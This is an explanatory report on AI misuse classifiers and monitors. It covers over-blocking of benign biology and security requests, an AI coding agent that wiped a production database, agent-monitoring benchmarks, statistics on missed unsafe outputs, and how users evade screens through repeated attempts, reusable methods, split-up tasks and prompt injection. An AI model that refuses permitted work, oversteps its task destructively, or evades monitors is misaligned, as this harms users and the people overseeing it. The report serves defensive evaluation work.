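The cybersecurity classifiers were also deliberately strict. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. This is in effect a lower threshold for blocking. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a weak jailbreak may unlock only requests inside the margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin "much larger than in any prior launch".

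Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure, like the 0.05% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, includes correct interventions. The average also covers all users, and a biology student would have had a far higher rate.

Fable 5 also had safeguards against helping to develop rival frontier models, and Anthropic initially hid these safeguards from users. Many AI researchers objected, including safety experts who usually side with the company. Anthropic then made them visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden false alarm is particularly hard to correct, because the user doesn't know to report it or try another model.

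On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Access returned on July 1.

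### What users lost

Blocked biology questions became a running joke. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quotes an observer saying the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made", and reports that some sessions stopped mid-task. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists bug reports, including one from a user who wanted help editing a résumé for a security job.

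One small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to the launch version. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, or 36%:

| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| School mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

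The overall 36% means little because it depends on the choice of subjects. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between school biology and virology could be due to chance. But the school biology result is clear enough, since the lowest true rate consistent with it is 78%. One of the blocked questions, about natural selection in giraffes, is classed as a misfire in the test, although blocking it is roughly what Anthropic had said would happen.

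How much a flag disrupts work also depends on the software around the model. The test ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which returned an error instead of an answer from Opus. If one of several cooperating agents receives such an error, the whole job can stop.

Even a working fallback has drawbacks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back, and the original request may trigger another fallback if it is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flag then pauses the conversation instead. To discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before any output appears.

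Some of the use that security workers lost was intentional, because Anthropic aimed to block penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. It acknowledged that this differs from a real attack only in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A classifier usually can't verify either from the text.

### The August changes and the 85% figure

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, then retrained it. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now reach Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback model, which is now the newer Opus 5.

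Anthropic reported that, in its own testing, the update "reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%" across its products. That percentage is a share of all biology-related fallbacks before the update, whether correct or mistaken, so it is not a false-positive rate.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gave the same percentage with a different denominator, stating that the safeguards fire 85% less often for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two figures agree if nearly all the earlier fallbacks came from such requests. But if 20 of every 100 fallbacks had come from dual-use requests (ones that could serve good or harmful ends), and the new classifier still caught them all, an 85% fall in the other 80 would reduce the total by only 68%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use content, but the announcement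 doesn't report its sensitivity, so readers can't tell how many additional dangerous requests now get through, if any.

The September release, Fable 5.1, also reduced cybersecurity interventions by about 60% per Claude Code session on average. Part of the drop came from a policy change that let the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. The classifier no longer targets requests that the policy newly allows, so interventions can fall even if the classifier is no more accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a wider cybersecurity safety margin because the model was more capable, and notes that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 60.9% for the same model with the lighter Mythos safeguards.

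Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps the same basic arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that in most Claude applications, Opus 4.8 answers after a cybersecurity flag and Opus 5 answers after a biology flag. Developers using the model through its API have to set up the fallback themselves. The page gives no new false-positive rate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes expanded programmes through which security and biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar biology classifiers on Opus 5.5.

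### Was the wide margin justified?

Anthropic bases its case on the size of the possible harm. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Harmful requests are also hard to recognise, because legitimate work can involve the same steps. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release of the whole model by weeks or months.

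This is a good argument for a temporary fallback. During such a delay, a biologist would have had to use Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model anyway, so they lost little by getting an answer from Opus 4.8. The argument is weaker for returning errors or hiding an intervention.

The argument also becomes weaker the longer the restrictions last. Anthropic largely restored school biology within two months, but in August it described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Vaccine researchers and security testers are among those who lose most, although their work can reduce the risks that the safeguards address. The verification programmes are a sensible remedy because they provide evidence about the user that the text lacks, but they help only the users Anthropic accepts. To judge whether the margin was justified, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous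 requests it stopped that a narrower one would have missed, and Anthropic's announcements don't include that number.

### Why delay matters more in stroke care

An untreated stroke destroys more brain tissue the longer it lasts. Emberson, Lees and colleagues (2014) measured how treatment delay affects recovery in *Effect of treatment delay, age, and stroke severity*, which combined data from 6,756 patients in nine randomised trials of alteplase, a clot-dissolving drug. The table shows the share of patients who had little or no disability three to six months later.

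| Time from first symptoms to treatment | With alteplase | Without | Extra good recoveries per 100 treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 hours | 32.9% | 23.1% | 10 |
| 3 to 4.5 hours | 35.3% | 30.1% | 5 |
| More than 4.5 hours | 32.6% | 30.6% | 2 (could be chance) |

The trials assigned the drug at random but not the delay, so patients in the three rows may have differed in other ways. Still, the benefit roughly halves from the first row to the second, which is why doctors often treat patients based on an examination and a plain CT scan instead of waiting for a more accurate test.

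Delaying a flagged AI output mainly harms the false positives, users who asked for something harmless, whereas delay in stroke care harms the true positives, patients who need treatment. An unsafe output does no damage until the system releases it, so a developer can wait for better evidence, but only for as long as users with harmless requests will tolerate the delay.

An automated check fits within that limit. The language-model judge in *StepShield* took between 180 and 890 milliseconds per check, depending mainly on whether it wrote out its reasoning. A human audit might take five minutes, and the case may wait in a queue for hours first. Few people would wait that long for a chatbot's answer. Human reviewers can more easily vet users in advance, as in Anthropic's verification programmes, because one slow decision then covers many later requests.

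Most human audits of outputs therefore happen after delivery, when they can only prevent further harm. Suppose an account receives one unsafe answer a day for 20 days. If an audit leads the provider to close the account after the third day, the user doesn't get the other 17 answers. But if the first answer contained everything the user needed, closing the account prevents no harm. So audits after delivery are more useful against fraud or a long hacking campaign than against the release of a single dangerous recipe.

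Auditors also need records to review. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default, partly to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and partly to identify false positives. It is also introducing a system for businesses that keeps the data on the customer's infrastructure. The customer then does any human review by default, which protects privacy but means Anthropic's reviewers may never see the case.

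### Agents that act in steps

An agent's mistakes can take effect before it finishes its task. *StepShield* cites a case from July 2025 in which an AI coding assistant wiped a start-up's production database during a routine migration. Even a correct verdict at the end of that job would have come too late to prevent the deletion.

The benchmark contains 9,429 recorded runs by coding agents, each 3 to 20 steps long. Language models wrote them, based on 127 patterns of real incidents. In every rogue run, a label marks the first step where the agent goes beyond its task and causes or risks harm. The monitors receive one step at a time and judge each action before the agent carries it out. An alert counts as early if it comes at the first rogue step or within the next three.

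The table compares a set of 847 text-matching rules, a language-model judge and a cascade of the two, tested on 108 rogue and 108 honest runs. The fifth column is sensitivity multiplied by the share of detections that were early.

| Monitor | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Early alerts, among detected rogue runs | Early alerts, among all rogue runs | Cost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
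| Rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | 20% | $0 |
| Judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | 85% | $0.30 |
| Rules, then judge | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | 30% | $0.08 |

The rules and the judge had fairly similar sensitivity, but the judge raised an early alert in four times as many rogue runs. On average, the rules fired five steps before the agent did anything wrong, and their timing was no better than chance.

*StepShield* gives no credit for such premature alerts, but their value depends on how the system or a reviewer responds to them. If the system stops the agent at the first alert, a premature alert prevents the later harm, but this policy would also stop more than three quarters of honest runs. If a person investigates the alert, finds nothing wrong and lets the agent continue, the harm still happens.

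The cascade escalates to the judge only the steps on which the rules are uncertain, as Google's cascade for Gemini does with prompts. These are 25.8% of steps, so the cascade saves 74.2% of the judge's cost. The saving barely changes when the share of rogue runs varies from 1% to 20%. But compared with using the judge alone, the cascade would save only about $2.80 over 1,000 honest runs of average length and wrongly flag about 390 more of them, a saving of less than one cent per extra false alarm. Sending every alert from the rules to the judge, instead of letting the rules flag runs themselves, would presumably remove many of these false alarms.

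The false-alarm figures are less certain than they look in the table. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, which included material used to develop the monitors, the judge wrongly flagged 36.4% of honest runs and the cascade 25.8%, the reverse of their order in the table. The judge's alerts were still early more often (59% compared with 41%).

Three security engineers also read 100 rogue runs step by step, and their joint verdicts were early 92% of the time. People can therefore recognise when an agent goes wrong, but a working agent may take three more steps before anyone opens the alert. Developers can still use human judgement in time by making the agent pause for approval before the few actions it can't undo, such as deleting a database. An hour's delay is usually much less harmful than losing the data.

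## Estimating the unsafe outputs that the screen misses

Blocking, fallback and audit happen only after the screen flags an output. When the screen misses an unsafe output, the user receives it like any other answer, and no auditor has a reason to review it. A developer who audits only flagged outputs can learn how many of the flags were wrong, but not how many unsafe outputs went unflagged.

### What an audit of flags leaves out

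Suppose a screen flags 600 outputs and lets a million through, and trained people audit every flag.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all audited | 80 | 520 | 600 |
| Not flagged, none audited | ? | ? | 1,000,000 |

Precision depends only on the top row and is 80/600, or 13%. Sensitivity also depends on the number of misses. It is 100% with no misses, 80% with 20, and 9% with 800. The audit results would be the same in all three cases. The false-positive rate is about 0.05% in each case, because nearly all of the million unflagged outputs are safe.

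Sensitivity calculated from the audited outputs alone would be 100%, because the audit couldn't have contained a miss. This is an extreme case of verification bias, the distortion that arises when people check mostly test-positive cases against the reference standard.

Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a milder example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Imaging shows abnormalities in 100 of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of these patients and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal images and find cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, imaging has a sensitivity of 91% (50/55) and a specificity of 58% (35/60). But doctors biopsy three quarters of the patients with abnormal images and only a tenth of the others, so the cancers that imaging missed are badly underrepresented.

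Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It assumes that unverified patients have the disease as often as verified patients with the same test result:

corrected sensitivity = (N₊ × d₊) / (N₊ × d₊ + N₋ × d₋)

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of all patients with positive and negative results, and d₊ and d₋ are the shares of verified patients in each group who have the disease. In the example, there are about 67 cancers among the patients with abnormal images (100 × 50/75) and 50 among the rest (400 × 5/40). This gives a corrected sensitivity of 57% and a corrected specificity of 91%.

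The correction is valid only if, among patients with the same test result, the choice of whom to verify doesn't depend on who is ill. If doctors had chosen those 40 patients because of worrying symptoms, they might have found every cancer in the group of 400, in which case the true sensitivity would be 93%. An AI developer would make the same mistake by auditing only the unflagged outputs that users had complained about. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, precision is also unbiased only if the decision to verify depends on the test result and no other information about the patient.

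The correction is also unreliable when there are few known misses. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, compared with 87% for one cancer and 100% for none. Cronin and Vickers re-examined a 2004 study of a swab test for cervical cancer that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Finding a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

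One suggested method is to verify a random sample of patients with negative results, large enough to include some missed cases. In medicine, this can require invasive procedures for people with no sign of disease. Reading a random chatbot answer causes no physical harm, though it takes time and involves some loss of privacy for the user.

### How stroke researchers find missed strokes

The main Dutch cohort included only stroke codes, so it left out any strokes that paramedics failed to suspect. Dekker and colleagues believe there were very few, because so many of the patients had a mimic or no measurable deficit. This shows that the crews had a low threshold for suspecting stroke, but it doesn't establish how many strokes they missed.

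*Activation of Emergency Department Stroke Protocol by Emergency Medical Services* counts the strokes that ambulance crews missed at one hospital, by comparing the crews' suspicions with the emergency department's diagnoses for all 23,061 patients who arrived by ambulance. The crews suspected a stroke in 743 patients, of whom 149 had one. Another 88 strokes were among the 22,318 other patients. The crews' sensitivity was therefore 63%, and a study limited to suspected patients would have left out more than a third of the strokes. *Not so FAST*, a case report, cites a review in which crews failed to recognise between 2% and 52% of the strokes they transported.

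Emergency departments also miss strokes, about 10% to 20% of ischaemic ones in the earlier studies cited in *Prevalence of delayed diagnosis of acute ischemic stroke*. Many of these patients get worse or come back, so *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* finds possible misses by looking for patients admitted with a stroke within 30 days of being sent home from an emergency department with another diagnosis. Some of the earlier visits had nothing to do with the stroke, so the total is an upper limit. The researchers therefore compare visits for dizziness or headache with visits for complaints that strokes rarely cause, such as back pain.

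A missed output often leaves no such trace. Someone who receives working instructions for a poison won't report them, and any harm may happen months later with no visible link to the conversation. The nearest equivalent is to reread an account's earlier outputs after a later one leads to a ban. This finds misses only among users who get caught, and only if the company still has the records.

### What random audits cost

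Suppose 20 of the million unflagged outputs are unsafe, or one in 50,000. The chance that n random audits find none of them is about (1 − 1/50,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 150,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of audits needed is roughly three divided by the miss rate. At five minutes per audit, one person working full time would need about six years to have a 95% chance of finding even one miss.

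If auditors read n outputs and find no misses, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/n. Even if they find none in 10,000 outputs, there could still be 300 misses in the million, and the screen's sensitivity could be as low as 21%.

To estimate the number of misses to within about 50%, auditors would need to find around 15, which would take about 770,000 random audits.

### Auditing the likeliest misses first

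Many misses probably score just below the threshold. If 18 of the 20 misses are in the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged outputs, about one in 556 of those outputs is unsafe. Auditing about 1,700 of them would take three or four weeks instead of six years and give a 95% chance of finding an unsafe one.

With a two-stage screen, it also makes sense to look for misses among the outputs that the first stage escalated and the second stage cleared. In the usable cascade described earlier, these made up only 5% of unflagged outputs but included 9.5 of the 14.5 misses.

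A sample that favours high scores contains too many misses, so the developer has to weight the results. Each miss counts as many times as there are outputs in its group, or stratum, for each one audited:

estimated misses = sum over strata of (outputs in stratum / outputs audited) × misses found

| Stratum | Outputs | Audited | Misses found | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 1% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
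| The rest | 990,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 99 | 0 |

The estimate is 20 misses, which gives a sensitivity of 80%. Without the weights, 4 misses in 12,000 audits would suggest 333 per million.

The zero in the second row is very uncertain, since that stratum could still contain almost 300 misses. If the auditors had found just one miss there, the estimated number of misses would have risen by 99 and the estimated sensitivity would have halved to 40%.

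These audits are worth keeping even though they usually find nothing, because a new jailbreak may produce unsafe outputs that the classifier gives very low scores. If it added 200 of them to the lower stratum, auditors who read only the top 1% would never see one, while 10,000 random audits of the rest would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one.

Probes trained on a safety classifier's activations may be a better way to choose outputs for audit than the classifier's own score. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained such probes to estimate the chance that a classifier's verdict was wrong. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had passed. Probes that read only the classifier's confidence score caught fewer in every comparison, because the classifier had passed many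 unsafe items with high confidence. Sandoval and Topcu used the probes to reverse doubtful verdicts, but the same estimates could rank outputs for audit.

Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day to measure the share of views that go to content violating its policies (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and a small minimum keeps that chance above zero for every item. To calculate the estimate, Pinterest weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection. Samples drawn using the risk scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as samples of the same size drawn by views alone.

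In simulations, the estimates stayed correct on average even when the risk scores became much less accurate, but the margin of error grew by up to 63%. Relying more heavily on the scores, by raising them to the fourth power, made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores.

### When labelling errors outnumber misses

A stronger model could label far more outputs than people can read, but even a small error rate would make the estimate far too high. Suppose the model labels all the unflagged outputs and correctly labels all 20 misses as unsafe, but also labels a small share of the safe outputs as unsafe. Because there are so many safe outputs, these errors would outnumber the 20 real misses.

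| Safe outputs that the labeller calls unsafe | Apparent misses per million | Apparent sensitivity of the screen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80% |
| 0.01% | 120 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 1,020 | 7% |
| 1% | 10,020 | 0.8% |

If the labeller instead failed to recognise a tenth of the misses, the estimate would only fall from 20 to 18. Dobi and colleagues therefore focus on reducing their labelling model's false positives. False positives also affect published prevalence figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A labeller with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would report about that figure even if no messages showed such signs. OpenAI cautions that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

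Rogan and Gladen published a correction for labelling errors in 1978. If r is the labeller's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate:

true rate = (apparent rate − f) / (r − f)

When unsafe outputs are rare, the correction works only if f is known very precisely. Suppose people check the labeller on 1,000 safe outputs and find 10 errors. The best estimate of f is 1%, but it could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the corrected number of misses per million could range from about 5,000 to below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) set the corrected rate to zero whenever the apparent rate was below its labeller's false-positive rate of 3.2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when r is close to f, because the denominator is close to zero.

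The choice of labeller can also change the conclusions. When Afrasyab had two models judge whether a new prompt reduced unsafe medical answers, one measured a fall of 24.7 percentage points and the other a fall of 13.1.

A stronger model is more useful for choosing what people read. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would pick out about 10,020 of the million outputs, including the 20 misses. People would need to audit about 1,500 of these for a 95% chance of finding a miss, a hundredth of the number needed without the model. But this finds only the misses that the model recognises, so it gives a lower limit on the total number of misses.

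If human auditors wrongly call 1% of safe outputs unsafe, 150,000 random audits would produce about 1,500 false misses and three real ones. A second auditor should therefore recheck every apparent miss. If the auditors' errors were independent, the second check would leave about 15 false misses, and a third would leave fewer than one.

### Red-team sets, planted cases and user reports

Red-team sets contain many unsafe outputs, so they can be used to measure sensitivity with relatively little review. But the results apply only to the attacks in the set, as with the red-team results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's screens. They can show that a jailbreak works, but not how many people used it last month. OpenAI reports that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It chose those conversations because the model was likely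 to fail in them, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

Developers can also plant known unsafe outputs in live traffic and count how many the screen flags. If it flags all of 300 planted outputs, the miss rate for outputs of that kind is probably below 1%. Planting outputs also tests whether the parts of the system are connected properly. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes tests of an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. A language model judged each test conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether it passed. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

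In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had recorded a suspected bug in 125, but the gate didn't use the judge's output. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, stopped responding, or broke a fixed rule. No statistical correction could have recovered the true defect rate, because the gate's result was always zero. A few planted defects would have exposed the fault in the gate, but planted cases, like red-team sets, measure sensitivity only to the kinds of output that someone thought to plant.

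User reports are easy to collect, but someone who asked for malicious software is unlikely to report receiving it. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the measured prevalence of violating content. Reports are more useful for harms that users don't want, such as insults or dangerous medical advice. They can supply examples for training, but they aren't a random sample because users choose which outputs to report.

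### Ranking alarms for audit

If auditors could clear false alarms faster, they would have more time for unflagged outputs. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to put the most likely false alarms at the front of the audit queue. They tested four combinations of monitor and dataset, which together produced 510 alarms about recorded runs of AI agents, 239 of them false.

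Positive-unlabeled learning trains a classifier on known examples of one class and an unlabeled mixture of both classes. Here the known class is "safe". For each combination, the known examples were 40 runs that the monitor had passed and that were verified as safe, and the alarms were the unlabeled mixture.

The monitor passed the known safe runs but flagged the false alarms, so the known safe runs are a poor guide to the false alarms. Standard methods can therefore learn to repeat the monitor's mistakes. Yan and colleagues mathematically shift the safe examples towards the monitor's alarm boundary, and reduce the training penalty for rating an alarm as safe when it plausibly is. They then train a single model to reproduce the ranking that several models trained this way agree on, and refine it by comparing related runs.

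The table gives the average number of false alarms near the front of each queue. The first row is calculated from the overall share of false alarms.

| Ranking method | Among the first 27 alarms | Among the first 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | About 13 | About 49 |
| Monitor's own score | 12.0 | 50.0 |
| Second opinion from Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model | 18.0 | 50.0 |
| PULDA, an earlier positive-unlabeled method | 17.0 | 53.3 |
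| Yan and colleagues' method | 22.7 | 65.0 |

The monitors' own scores were no better than chance at finding false alarms. The new method was clearly better, but about 16% of the first 27 alarms were genuine, so dismissing them unread would be unsafe. In a larger test of 4,054 alarms, it found 94 false alarms in the first 5% of the queue, compared with 66 for PULDA.

The method does not estimate how many unsafe runs the monitor missed, because it ranks only alarms and the only unflagged runs it uses are already known to be safe. A developer who looked only at the front of the queue could also underestimate the monitor's precision, since 16% of the alarms there were genuine, compared with 53% of all alarms. Estimating precision still requires a random sample of alarms.

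### Drift and recalibration

A screen's miss rate can rise as users and attackers change their behaviour, which is known as drift. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measured this with ten months of data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks that a baseline detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining with human labels worked best. Retraining on the detector's own classifications was cheaper, and worked well if the original detector had enough training data and the updates were frequent.

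The number of blocked outputs may not change when misses increase. Sandoval and Topcu instead tracked their probes' estimates of how often the classifier was wrong. They gradually added a new category of harm to Llama Guard 3's traffic until it made up 30%. Their monitor detected the change in all 100 runs, but typically only when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. It also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs with no change. A campaign that produced one output in 10,000 would be a far smaller share of traffic than anything they tested.

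After each alarm, the researchers labelled up to 1,200 new items and retrained the probes. This restored performance to within a set tolerance in 79 of 100 cases, usually with no more than 600 labels. In a test with several attack campaigns in a row, two later campaigns never triggered an alarm because the monitor's baseline already included earlier attacks. All the drift was simulated, so changes in real traffic may be harder to detect.

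Regular audits can reveal smaller changes, but slowly. In the stratified example, auditing 2,000 high-scoring outputs a month would find 3.6 misses on average. Suppose the developer investigates whenever auditors find eight or more. Even if nothing had changed, this rule would trigger an investigation in about 3% of months. If the average doubled, it would trigger one in only about 43% of months, and if the average tripled, in about 84%.

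Developers should therefore recalibrate after any change that is likely to matter, such as a new version of the guarded model, a revised policy, a large new group of users or a widely shared jailbreak. They should not wait for the audits to detect a difference. They also need a new threshold when prevalence changes, even if the classifier is as accurate as before.

An apparent increase in misses may also come from the labeller's errors, which mostly push the estimate up when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat sudden rises with suspicion. They relabel the same items, and experts check those that most influence the result. Before replacing the risk-scoring model, they check that the old and new versions give similar prevalence estimates.

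A developer can reuse earlier audits after changing a threshold if it has kept the audited outputs and recorded each one's chance of selection. It can run the new screen on those outputs and use the same weights to estimate how many unsafe outputs the new screen would have missed. That estimate applies to the old traffic, so the developer still needs new random audits to check whether it holds for later traffic.

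## Users who try to avoid detection

A stroke causes the same symptoms whether or not a paramedic is checking for them. Some users of AI models, however, look for unsafe outputs that the screen will clear, and change their approach when it blocks them. The nearest equivalent in stroke care may be the Oslo paramedics whom Bugge and colleagues suspected of embellishing symptoms, though those paramedics would have been trying to get patients to the second stage, which these users want to avoid.

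A screen's measured sensitivity therefore describes past attempts. Suppose users make 10,000 attempts a month to get unsafe outputs, and the screen catches 99% of them. Then a method that the screen never catches becomes public, and people use it for another 2,000 attempts. Sensitivity falls to 9,900 in 12,000, or 82.5%, although the classifier has not changed. The number of flags also stays the same, so the developer's daily counts would not show the drop.

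### Repeated attempts

A user who needs only one unsafe output can keep trying. If the screen catches each attempt with probability s, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is 1 − sⁿ. With a sensitivity of 99%:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one passes | Average number of flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 69 | 50% | 68 |
| 100 | 63% | 99 |
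| 500 | 99% | 495 |

A sensitivity of 99.9% would only make the user try about ten times as often for the same chance of success.

But the same 100 attempts raise about 99 flags. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, an ordinary user would need about 200,000 harmless exchanges to raise that many. A provider that counts flags per account can therefore catch a user it would eventually miss if it judged each output separately.

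Suppose the provider closes an account after a set number of flags. The next table shows the chance that an attacker gets an unsafe output before the account is closed, and the chance that a harmless user loses their account within 1,000 exchanges. The false-positive rate is 0.05% for the ordinary user and 1% for the security researcher.

| Flags before closure | Attacker succeeds first | Ordinary user loses account | Security researcher loses account |
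|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 39% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 3% | 1.4% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 10% | Practically 0% | 54% |

A limit of ten flags works well for ordinary users but would close more than half of the researchers' accounts. Harmless users may also rephrase a question after a mistaken block, which can trigger several flags in a row. A person should therefore review the flagged messages before the provider closes an account.

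### When one method keeps working

These calculations assume that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of avoiding detection. But a sensitivity of 99% could also mean that one method in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. A single attempt with a randomly chosen method would still have a 1% chance of success, but a user who found the working method could reuse it and succeed every time.

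Suppose a user finds a method that evades the screen on the 100th attempt, then uses it 900 more times. The screen flags 99 of the 1,000 attempts, a sensitivity of about 10%. If the attempts were independent, it would have flagged about 990. Adding a second stage won't help if the method keeps the first stage's score below the threshold.

Counting flags by account still works while a user is searching for a way to avoid detection. It is much less effective against someone who learned the method from another person, since their account may have no flags. Developers also need to find these methods themselves, through red-teaming and audits of unflagged outputs.

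### Reading the whole conversation

A user may also spread a harmful task over several requests that each look harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests whether monitors can recognise such tasks. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of an AI agent working with a user and software tools. In some, the user splits a harmful task into 3 to 13 requests. In others, a tool returns text containing a malicious instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Language models wrote most of the material, including the tools' replies.

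The monitors rate how suspicious each step is from 1 to 10. The table shows the share of harmful transcripts that each of four monitors caught when at most 10% of harmless transcripts could raise an alarm. All four used Gemma 4, an open model from Google.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split-up tasks caught | Injection attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latest message only, judging the agent's action | 78% | 82% |
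| Whole conversation, judging the overall purpose of the tasks | 96% | No usable threshold |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 99.7% |
| Quotations from the conversation, judging the agent's action | 93% | 99.5% |

Reading the whole conversation reduced the share of split-up tasks that were missed from 22% to about 5%. The monitor that judged overall purpose failed on prompt injection because the harmless transcripts also contained malicious instructions, which the agent had ignored. It gave 63% of these harmless transcripts the highest score, so no threshold could separate them from the attacks.

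A 10% false-alarm budget is very generous. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, more than 99% of the conversations flagged at that rate would be harmless, even with the monitor that caught 96% of split-up tasks. With a 2% budget, five of the six combinations of the first three monitors and the two threats had no usable threshold. These monitors could flag conversations for closer review, but they are far too inaccurate to be used to block users.

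Pramod and colleagues also scored the timing of alarms, giving credit only if the first alarm fell between the agent's first harmful step and the step that completed the task. By this measure, the best monitor in the table succeeded on only half of the split-up tasks, mostly because its alarms came too early. Of 21 early alarms reviewed from three monitors, 18 were about preparation for the harmful task. Such alarms are arguably successes if the aim is to identify users who are planning harm.

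Whether a flagged refusal counts as a false alarm also depends on the screen's aim. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitor that judged overall purpose still flagged 95% of the conversations. The benchmark counts these flags as false alarms because no harm followed. In a screen for accounts, however, a refused request is evidence about the user, and ignoring refusals would discard most of the record of that user's failed attempts.

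These results don't establish how well the monitors would detect people who adapt to them. In a small test, a language model that could reword stored transcripts, but not change the actions the agent had already taken, got at most 5 of 40 past a monitor. Pramod and colleagues contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, where the agent is the attacker and can design its own actions. There, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of 40 attacks in all ten trials at a false-positive rate of 1%. The settings differ, but the contrast suggests a monitor's measured sensitivity depends heavily on how much freedom the attacker has in the test.

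### The cost of long histories

A monitor that rereads the conversation after every message does much more work than one that reads each message once. For N messages of equal length, the total amount of reading is:

1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1) / 2

Rereading the whole conversation after each new message takes 2,628 message readings for a 72-message conversation, about 36 times as many as reading each message once. Doubling the length of the conversation roughly quadruples the total. Checking only after the agent's messages would reduce the work but not change this pattern.

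Asking the monitor to reason at length adds to the cost. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, the monitor wrote 38 to 113 times as much text when asked to do this. Accuracy on split-up tasks rose slightly with Gemma 4 and fell slightly with Qwen3.6, another open model.

A system can avoid the rereading by having the guarded model assess its own conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Claude. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude reports any potential harm, its type and a priority for human review. Claude's calculations for the earlier text are still in memory, so the system only has to process the new instruction and generate a few words.

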